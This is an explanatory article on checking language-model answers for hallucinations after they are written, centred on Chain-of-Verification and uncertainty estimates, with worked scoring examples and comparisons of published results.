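# Checking a language model's answer after it is written: Chain-of-Verification, uncertainty estimates and what they cost

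## Hallucinations and the idea of checking an answer afterwards

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are true, which makes the false ones hard to spot. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Developers try to reduce hallucinations by changing how they train the model, giving it documents to work from, or testing its answer after it is written but before anyone relies on it. The last approach is called post-hoc checking. Most post-hoc checks send further requests to the same model, sometimes a dozen or more for one answer, so their value depends on how many errors they catch for the extra computation.

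### Why the same question can get different answers

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), the text so far is "The Bank of Canada is expected to", and a model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold".

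The software usually draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, though it could always take the most likely one. If the model continues that sentence ten times, about six of the continuations will contain "raise", three "cut" and one "hold". Each answer drawn this way is called a sample. Samples are produced in the same way except for the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices.

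A setting called temperature, T, controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the bank example become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. At T = 2 the probabilities become more even, and "raise" drops to 47%. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew their samples at temperature 1 to see the variation, and drew one further answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer.

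The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if a model gives each token in a twenty-token answer a probability of 0.95, it will produce that exact answer only about 36% of the time. Most of the other answers it samples may just be rewordings. But sometimes they differ on the facts, and a person who sees only one answer can't tell whether the others disagree with it.

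### Confabulations and consistent errors

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. In an example from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model describes SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper the model cited exists, and much of the description is right, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the reference was real would have missed the error.

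Writers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning mistakes such as 1 + 1 = 3, which they treat as a separate failure, while others include almost anything a model gets wrong. Farquhar and colleagues think the broad use is unhelpful because it groups together errors with different causes. They focus on confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

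Their example is a medical question about sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. When asked for the drug's target several times in identical words, a model sometimes answers G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation. The G12D answers are confabulations. They are worded as confidently as the correct answer, so a reader can detect the problem only by comparing the samples.

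Suppose that the model had answered G12D every time. That would be a consistent error, a false answer that the model gives whenever someone repeats the question. Farquhar and colleagues mention several sources of such errors, including common misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and say that their method does not address them. Comparing samples cannot expose a consistent error because the samples agree. The two kinds of error differ in degree, since a model might give the same wrong answer nine times in ten, but the difference affects which checks could work.

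Confabulations seem to come largely from limited knowledge of a subject. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented, and they did worse on the obscure real items. The researchers guess that such items leave enough traces in the training data to prompt an answer, but too few to make it reliable.

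### How often models hallucinate

The hallucination rate depends on the questions and the method of counting. *HalluHard* is designed to be difficult. It contains 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-ups, and an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

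Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in more recent models. It has 3,000 questions, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* rules out tools such as web search. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have held back, so a model that refused every question would score 0%.

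A hallucination rate can be very different from an error rate in the everyday sense. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, the highest accuracy it had measured, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 24 questions in every 100. The rate can also change a lot between one model and its successor. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

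Refusals also make hallucination rates harder to compare in tests of code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models name software packages that do not exist, and finds rates between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions for five models. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts.

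### Checking after the answer rather than before

A post-hoc check tests an answer after the model has produced it and does not change the model. Retrieval happens before the answer, when the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. It reduces some errors much more than others. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, web search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of claims the cited source still failed to support the content. In coding, search did not help that model, as 29.0% of responses contained a hallucination with search and 25.7% without it. Training changes the model itself. Farquhar and colleagues judge that efforts to train models to be truthful have been only partly successful, and only those who control a model can train it. A post-hoc check can work through the same interface that any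 customer uses, and it can supplement retrieval or training as well as replace them.

It also helps to check early in a conversation, because a model's input includes everything it has already written, including its errors. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. They also found that the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on for questions that called for citations. They think the models were building on their own mistakes.

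Some checks look for outside evidence, as a human fact-checker would. Others use only the model, mostly in one of two ways. One is to ask new questions about the draft. In Chain-of-Verification, the best-known method of this type, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and then revises the draft. If the draft names G12D as the target of sotorasib, a verification question might ask which KRAS mutation the drug acts on, and the system can compare the reply with the draft.

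The other approach is to estimate how uncertain the model is. A system can sample several answers and measure how much they differ in meaning, which is the idea behind semantic entropy, or it can ask the model how confident it is. The result is usually a score. A score that indicates high uncertainty suggests that the answer is unreliable but doesn't identify a better one. If the samples are split between G12C and G12D, for example, the score doesn't show which is right. Verification questions, by contrast, produce new material that can be used to correct the answer, though it comes from the same model and may also be wrong.

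The system then has to act on the result. It can revise the answer, perhaps after looking the matter up. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or by withholding an answer that the check has flagged. Or it can show the answer with a warning and let the reader decide. Abstaining is the safest of these against false statements, but every false alarm then deprives the user of a correct answer. That may be acceptable for a question about a drug target but probably isn't in a casual quiz, so designers have to set the threshold for acting according to how the system will be used.

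### How researchers score a check

Precision and recall are the simplest measures of how well a check finds wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a check flags 10 answers, 8 of which are wrong. The check's precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags, 8 out of 20, or 40%. Flagging more answers generally raises recall and lowers precision.

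Researchers also use precision and recall to describe the answers themselves. If a question has ten correct items and a model lists four, three of them correct, the list has a precision of 75% and a recall of 30%. Fan and colleagues warn that precision alone can make a model that says very little look better than it is. The warning also applies to any check that works by deleting claims.

When a check gives a score instead of a yes or no, its precision and recall depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in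 five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A user may care more about how accurate the remaining answers are once the doubtful ones are withheld. Farquhar and colleagues measure this with rejection accuracy, the model's accuracy on the answers left after a system withholds those with the highest suspicion scores. In the same example, three of the five answers are right, or 60%. Withholding the most suspect answer raises accuracy to three out of four, or 75%. Withholding the next as well, which happens to be right, lowers it to two out of three. Abstaining more therefore does not always make a system more accurate, even when the check has a respectable AUROC. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, Farquhar and colleagues also report AURAC, the area under the curve of these accuracies across all cut-offs. Unlike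 AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on how accurate the model was to begin with.

Long answers must be scored differently, because one paragraph can mix true and false statements. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into separate factual claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. If a short biography contains ten claims and Wikipedia supports seven, its FActScore is 70%. The score depends on the quality of the source, since a true claim that Wikipedia omits counts against the text. FActScore also measures precision, so it has the weakness already mentioned, and a biography of two safe sentences can score 100%.

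All these measures depend on someone or something deciding which claims are true. Human judgement is slow, so most large tests use another language model instead. For *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and label just over 120 claims from ten responses. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the benchmark's automatic judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. A difference of a few points between two checks may therefore be due as much to the judge as to the checks.

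## Chain-of-Verification: questions the model asks about its own draft

Language models often answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used this observation to develop Chain-of-Verification in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The same model carries out every step without documents or web search, so any information the check adds comes from the model's training. A conference version with the same title (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024) adds comparisons with other methods.

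### From draft to revised answer

The researchers illustrate the procedure with the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York." ChatGPT's list began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Of the three, only Trump was born there. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.

This list is the baseline response, the draft the model writes in the ordinary way. In the second step, the model receives the request and the draft, and writes verification questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the third step, it correctly answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg. In the last step, it receives the draft with the questions and answers, and writes a new list that leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg and begins with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

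ChatGPT also named Clinton and Bloomberg when the researchers reworded the request. A check that only repeated the request might therefore have produced the same two names each time and missed the error, while a question about birthplace exposed it. This is only one example, but it suggests that verification questions can catch some errors that a model repeats, if the model can recall the right fact when asked a different question.

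The procedure needs no training, only a prompt for each step. In the main experiments, each prompt contained three worked examples for the model to imitate (few-shot prompting). In the planning prompt, each example paired a passage with a list of its facts and a question about each fact. The model chooses the wording of its questions. If a passage dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, for instance, the model might ask when the war started and ended.

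The prompt for the final step gives the original passage, then the words "From another source", and then the verification questions with their answers. In the worked examples, the rewritten passage keeps what the two sources agree on, but the same model wrote both. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, notes that asking the questions separately reduces the influence of the draft's wording, but the answers still draw on the same memory. Agreement between the draft and the answers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked the matter up separately.

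### What the model sees when it answers

The planning and revision calls must include the draft, but the answering step between them can omit it. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ mainly in what the prompt contains when the model answers the verification questions.

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers a question | How the answers lead to a revision |
|---|---|---|
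| Joint | The request, the draft, and the questions and answers so far | The model compares and revises in one step |
| Two-step | The list of questions and its answers so far | The model compares and revises in one step |
| Factored | One question | The model compares and revises in one step |
| Factor+revise | One question | Separate calls compare each fact with its answer before the revision |

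In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and their answers in one continuous output. This is simple and takes little compute, but the draft's errors remain in the context while the model checks them. In the two-step variant, the model answers the questions in a new call that doesn't include the draft. It can no longer copy from the draft, but a mistake in its first answer can still influence the next.

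Factored verification removes that influence too by answering each question in a separate call. It also allows longer lists of questions, because they no longer have to fit into one input. It requires more calls, but the system can run them at the same time.

The factor+revise variant adds a separate step that compares the draft with the verification answers. In a further call for each fact, the model receives the original statement, the verification question and its answer, and labels the statement consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. If the statement is partially consistent, the model also writes out the consistent part. It then writes the final answer from the consistent facts. Without this comparison step, the model has to detect contradictions while rewriting the text.

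In the researchers' illustration, the draft mentions Texas's "de facto secession in the 1835 Texas Revolution". Asked when Texas seceded, the model answers 1836, and the comparison step flags a conflict. The revised text drops the whole clause, including the undisputed statement that Mexico still regarded Texas as its territory. The conflict also did not prove the draft wrong. Its date was defensible because the revolution began in 1835, though Texas declared independence in 1836.

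### Why a visible draft spoils the check

In most texts, later statements agree with earlier ones, and language models tend to follow that pattern. If the input already contains the claim that Clinton was born in New York, a model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as a tendency to copy or repeat.

Earlier in 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues had shown in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* how strongly a model's earlier statement could influence what it wrote next. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, chosen so that a wrong answer would lead the model to support it with a specific false claim. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a new session GPT-4 correctly said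 that 13 does not divide 9677. Over the three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers re-tested only false claims, so the result does not show how many true ones the models would also have rejected.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared visible and hidden answers directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. The second prompt either displayed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and sometimes included advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer.

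Simple copying does not fully explain this. In a test where the model had to pick the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its answer with the wrong one, and it switched 74.5% of the time, so it was clearly still reading the question. The difference between visible and hidden answers also disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models tend to stay consistent with what they take to be their own choices. Either explanation is a reason to keep the draft out of the call that answers the question. But the experiment does not show whether hiding the draft makes the final text more accurate, because it measured how often the model changed its answer, and a model can also change from a right answer to a wrong one.

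### The original experiments

Dhuliawala and colleagues mainly tested Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that is now far behind the leading systems. It had no training in following instructions, which is why the prompts relied on worked examples. The software always chose the most likely token, so chance played no part in the drafts. The four tests were:

- **Wikidata lists.** There were 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with different professions and cities. The public database Wikidata supplied the correct answers, typically about 600 per question.
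- **Wiki-Category lists.** These 55 questions came from the titles of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films or endemic orchids of Vietnam. Each had about eight correct answers.
- **MultiSpanQA.** The 418 questions each had several short answers, as in "Who invented the first printing press and in what year?" The model had to answer them without the supporting text.
- **Biographies.** The model wrote short lives of named people, and an automatic judge compared the facts with Wikipedia to calculate the FActScore.

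The table gives precision for the two list tests and F1 for MultiSpanQA. F1 is a type of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. The draft column shows Llama 65B's scores without any check.

| Test | Measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wiki-Category lists | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
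| MultiSpanQA | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Every variant improved on the draft, and in every test hiding the draft gave better results than leaving it visible, though the size of the gain varied a lot. On the Wikidata lists, precision rose from 0.29 with the draft visible to 0.36 with it hidden. On MultiSpanQA, the joint variant had already achieved seven of the nine points of improvement. In the biographies, which were the longest texts, hiding the draft added about three points. The largest single gain there, nearly eight points, came from explicitly comparing each fact with its answer, a step that gets less attention than hiding the draft.

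The results do not show whether each verification question needs its own call. The two-step variant did better on one list test and the factored variant on the other, but with 55 or 56 questions per test, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Extra writing alone did not produce similar gains. The researchers also tested Llama 2 70B Chat, a model trained to follow instructions, with and without a request to think step by step. The request lowered its precision on the Wikidata lists from 0.12 to 0.08 and barely changed its FActScore. The comparison with Llama 65B is only indirect because the models differ.

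Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared their biography score of 71.4 with those of commercial systems of the time: 58.7 for ChatGPT and 61.6 for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. They found it particularly impressive that a model without search could beat one with it. The automatic judge may account for much of that lead, since human annotators in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored PerplexityAI's biographies at 71.5. The annotators gave ChatGPT 58.3, much closer to the judge's score. Even by the automatic scores, PerplexityAI remained ahead on the rarest facts, where a model has the least in its memory to check against.

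### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

Hiding the draft does not help much if the question repeats its claim. "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" includes the claim being checked, while "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" leaves the model to supply the place. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three kinds of question on the Wiki-Category lists. With factored verification, precision was 0.22 when the model wrote open questions, 0.19 when it wrote yes-or-no questions, and 0.16 with a fixed template that asked whether each item answered the original question.

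When the draft was visible, open and yes-or-no questions both gave 0.15. That makes sense if open questions help by hiding the claim, since the claim still appears in the draft. But the differences are small for a test of 55 questions, so on their own they would be weak support for this explanation.

Individual exchanges with ChatGPT illustrate the problem. Asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly answered 29 July 1957. Asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes. Asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it answered Washington. Asked whether he was born in Boston, it answered yes, then named the hospital in Washington where he was born without correcting the contradiction.

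The same weakness has turned up in a check that had the evidence available. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that gave a model a video frame and a claim and asked whether the frame supported the claim. The model approved all 40 claims, including some that the researchers had deliberately made false. It confirmed that a car was blue when the frame contained no car. Its reasons only restated the claims, and the researchers concluded that it was not using the image at all. Forty claims is a small sample, but a check that approves every claim has no value.

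### Why 17% and 70% do not contradict each other

On the Wikidata lists, only about 17% of the people Llama 65B named were correct answers. When the researchers asked the model a verification question about each person, it answered about 70% of these questions correctly. The two percentages measure success at different tasks, so the difference between them is not a gain in accuracy.

The first measure is the share of listed people who belong on the list. To do well on it, the model has to recall people who have a certain profession and come from a certain city. The second is the share of correct answers to questions about people the model has already named, and these questions are usually easier. In the New York example, Clinton's entry counts as a failure by the first measure because she does not belong on the list, while the answer "Chicago" counts as a success by the second. A model could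 answer every verification question correctly even if nobody on its list belonged there.

That would be ideal for a check, because the answers would expose every error. Yet the best precision after checking was 36%, far below 70%. As a rough illustration of how this can happen, suppose the model lists 100 people, of whom 17 belong, and answers 70% of the questions correctly in both groups. If the system keeps everyone whose answer matches the requested city, it keeps about 12 of the 17 correct entries. Among the 83 wrong entries, the model answers about 25 questions incorrectly. If all of those answers name the requested city, those 25 people stay on the list too, and the list's precision is 12 out of 37, or 32%.

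This is the worst case under these assumptions, and the real result was only slightly better. One possible reason is that the model's mistakes about a person are related. If it wrongly associates someone with Boston, it can put that person on the Boston list and then answer "Boston" to the verification question, even when it cannot see the draft. The revision step may also have kept some names that the answers had contradicted. The published averages do not distinguish between these explanations, but the first would be a consistent error, which a model cannot find by consulting its own memory.

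### What the check removed

A check can raise precision by correcting wrong claims or just by deleting them, but only correction gives the reader more correct information. In the Wikidata results, the average number of wrong names per question fell 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68. The average number of correct names also fell, by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the second loss relatively small. It is small compared with the number of errors removed, but the check also removed more than a third of the correct answers. Over all 56 questions, the number of correct names fell from about 33 to 21, and the number of wrong names from about 165 to 38. The average list shrank from three or four names to one. Since at most 21 correct names remained, at least 35 of the 56 final lists contained no correct name.

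The counts for the other list test are less reliable. For the two-step variant, the table gives averages of 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong items, which would mean a precision of 0.49, but the printed precision is 0.21. The factored counts, 0.52 and 1.52, would give 0.25 instead of the printed 0.22. At least one number in each row must be wrong, so only the Wikidata counts, which match their precisions, are reliable enough to calculate what was lost.

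For the biographies, the researchers report the FActScore and the average number of facts. Multiplying the two estimates how many supported facts each biography contained on average. Llama 65B's drafts averaged 16.6 facts with a score of 55.9%, or about 9.3 correct facts and 7.3 wrong ones. After factor+revise, the biographies averaged 12.3 facts with a score of 71.4%, or about 8.8 correct and 3.5 wrong. The table gives the same estimates for the other variants and for a second experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 together with a related model, InstructGPT.

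| Biographies | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, draft | 55.9 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3, draft | 45.3 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Factor+revise, with InstructGPT | 68.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

These are approximations, because Min and colleagues define FActScore as the average of the percentages for individual texts, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. If one biography has 20 facts, all supported, and another has 2, neither supported, the FActScore is 50% and the average length is 11 facts. Multiplying the two gives 5.5 supported facts per biography, but the true average is 10. The error is probably much smaller for biographies of similar length, but a difference of half a fact could come from the calculation.

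Subject to that caution, the check did much less damage in the biographies than in the lists. Factor+revise removed about half of the wrong facts and roughly one in twenty of the correct ones. It kept more correct facts and removed more wrong ones than the joint and factored variants, so the separate comparison seems to have helped with both.

The totals still suggest that the check worked more by deletion than by correction. If the model had corrected all of its errors, the biographies would have stayed the same length and the number of correct facts would have risen to more than 16. Instead, that number fell slightly, and the biographies lost about four facts each. The prompt encourages deletion because its worked examples give a replacement only for partially consistent statements. For an inconsistent statement, the model writes only the label.

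The averages may hide some corrections. A check that fixed one error and deleted one correct fact would leave the number of correct facts unchanged. Huang therefore recommends counting corrections and new errors separately, which requires tracking each claim from the draft to the final text.

The results on MultiSpanQA are the clearest sign that the model corrected errors as well as deleting them. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50, and recall rose from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting items cannot increase recall, so the revised answers must have contained correct items that were missing from the drafts. The form of the questions probably explains the difference. If a draft gives the wrong year for the printing press, the answer to a question about the year can replace it. In a list of politicians born in New York, finding that Clinton was born in Chicago is a reason to remove her but doesn't suggest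 a replacement.

Deletion can be useful, since a short, reliable biography may be better than a long one full of errors. But it makes FActScore a poor way to compare methods that delete different amounts. The second experiment included SelfCheckGPT, which compares a text with other samples from a model and removes the sentences they do not support. At its strictest setting, one version scored 76.5, compared with 68.6 for Chain-of-Verification, but its biographies had only 3.0 facts on average. About 2.3 of those were correct, while Chain-of-Verification kept 6.2 correct facts. At the settings the researchers chose for their main comparison, the two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored 60.6 and 61.7, and both kept fewer than four correct facts per biography.

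Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that having fewer facts does not by itself explain a higher score. When they cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, its FActScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. This answers the objection that short texts automatically score well, but not the one about selective deletion, because cutting off the end of a text removes facts by position, while a check removes the ones that look doubtful.

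### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Dhuliawala and colleagues state that their method reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them, and that a revised answer can still mislead. They tested only directly stated factual errors, so the results do not cover faulty reasoning or unsupported opinions. The extra questions and answers require more computation, but a user who can read them can partly see why the answer changed.

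The most basic limit is the model's own knowledge. If it has never learned where a person was born, asking the question separately will not produce the fact. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Chain-of-Verification without outside tools brought essentially no improvement, apparently because the model lacked the reference values it needed. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected that adding a search engine to the answering step would help, but they did not test it.

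Later papers apply the idea of hiding the draft to training instead of prompting. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model partly by having it answer questions from source documents without seeing its original response, then penalising any mismatch between those answers and the response. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) likewise trains models on examples in which the answer to a verification question does not depend on the first response.

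## How self-verification has fared on later models and other tasks

The first tests of Chain-of-Verification used a 2023 model and mostly required it to recall facts. Researchers have since tried the method on newer models, usually with problems in mathematics, science or everyday reasoning. The results are uneven, and part of the largest reported gain may come from how the researchers scored the answers.

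### Nine models on seven tests

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared Chain-of-Verification with other self-correction methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark they assembled from seven existing tests. They drew about 100 questions from each test and tried Chain-of-Verification on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

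| Test | Task | Plain prompt | Chain-of-Verification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | 80.76 | 83.04 | +2.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 79.96 | 78.54 | −1.42 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 18.56 | 37.41 | +18.85 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 86.46 | 92.23 | +5.77 |
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 61.23 | 71.12 | +9.89 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 75.12 | 79.30 | +4.18 |
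| HumanEval | Short computer programs | 72.71 | 76.96 | +4.25 |

The paper's text gives the GPQA gain as 23.24 points, while the table gives 18.85. The table is the better source because its figure matches the average of the nine individual results.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B strongly affected several of the other averages. With the plain prompt it solved only 19.86% of the HumanEval problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B solved 79.11%, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain its low score. Chain-of-Verification raised its score to 56.73%. Without QwQ, the average gain on HumanEval shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.2, and the gain on HotpotQA from 2.3 points to 0.9. Of the seven benchmarks, HotpotQA is the closest to factual recall, the method's intended use.

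Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction adds little to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their evidence on Chain-of-Verification is thin because they tested it on only two such models, QwQ and DeepSeek-V3, and reported only baseline scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3 is a borderline case, which they included because it had learned some of its reasoning from R1. With Chain-of-Verification, DeepSeek-V3 gained 20.8 points on GPQA and 5.9 on AQuA, moved by less than a point on three tests, and lost 9.1 points on HumanEval and 12.3 on MATH.

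On 150 MATH problems, the check raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0% but used an average of 2,019 tokens per problem, about two and a half times as many as the plain prompt. Most self-correction methods also slowed down the three models that the researchers timed, and DeepSeek-V3 took notably longer than the other two. The paper's count of one call per problem for Chain-of-Verification is harder to trust, because in its own example the model answers five verification questions, which would take eight calls in all if each question had a separate call.

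### A gain that starts below chance

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing blindly would get about 25% right. With the plain prompt, six of the nine models scored less than that, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.5%. On 100 questions, blind guessing would score that low less than once in ten thousand attempts. Ignorance can't explain these results, so either the models often gave answers that the scoring program did not recognise, or they had to answer without seeing the options.

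If the models were failing on format, any method that made them write the answer again could raise the score. The last prompt in Chain-of-Verification repeats the question and asks for the final answer in a box, which gives the model another chance to use the right format. The paper prints no GPQA example that would show whether this happened, but other methods that rewrite the answer gained about as much. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and then revises it, gained 22.1 points. Oddly, GPT-3.5 also scored higher than the much stronger GPT-4o, both with and without the check.

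A later experiment also suggests that the large gain on GPQA in CorrectBench was mostly a recovery from an abnormally low starting point. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Verification with three of the same models on 100 GPQA questions. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 53% to 46%, whereas in CorrectBench it had risen from 15.6% to 39.1%. Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 26% instead of rising from 7.5% to 36.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 21% to 18% instead of rising from 9.7% to 15.4%. The two studies did not use identical questions and prompts, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

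### Fixing some answers and spoiling others

Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They adapted the factored variant of Chain-of-Verification to reasoning problems. Each model solved a problem step by step, wrote two to four questions about particular steps, answered them and revised its solution once. Each test had 100 problems, except AMC23, which has 40. The table averages the published scores over the eight models.

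| Test | Task | Step by step only | Chain-of-Verification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Hard competition mathematics | 18.4 | 24.6 | +6.3 |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 33.1 | 35.4 | +2.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.6 | 34.3 | +0.6 |
| AMC23 | Competition mathematics | 39.1 | 45.0 | +5.9 |
| MathQA | Arithmetic word problems | 70.9 | 62.9 | −8.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 78.6 | 75.6 | −3.0 |

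Accuracy rose in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and test, fell in 23 and stayed the same in 7, for an average gain of about 0.7 points. Overall, it rose for Qwen2.5 32B and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and fell for the other five. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B was one of the five whose accuracy fell.

The check helped on tests where the models began with low scores and hurt on those where they began with high ones. This pattern is likely because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the answers right, and a check fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, which is zero when *a* = *f*/(*f* + *b*). If *a* is higher than that, the check lowers accuracy.

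Tie and colleagues measured both shares by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers that they had already sorted into right and wrong. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification fixed 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Because Claude already answered 88.29% of the questions correctly, the fixes add 6.1 percentage points to its accuracy and the spoiled answers subtract 5.9. The net gain of 0.2 points matches the result of the main test. At these rates, checking would lower the accuracy of a model that already answered more than about 89% of the questions correctly. The two shares will vary with the model and the questions, but a check that worked well on weak models has to spoil a much smaller share of right answers to be useful on strong ones.

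Samanta and colleagues got worse results with their own correction loop, Thought-ICS. The model writes its solution one step at a time, then judges whether the answer is right. If it thinks the answer is wrong, it looks for the first faulty step and starts again from there. When the model judged its own answers, it spoiled 10.9% of the right ones and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong, the same loop raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points. The main difficulty was therefore recognising mistakes rather than repairing them. The researchers made the loop useful without this help by restoring the first answer whenever the model flagged an error but couldn't find it, or kept revising until it ran out of attempts.

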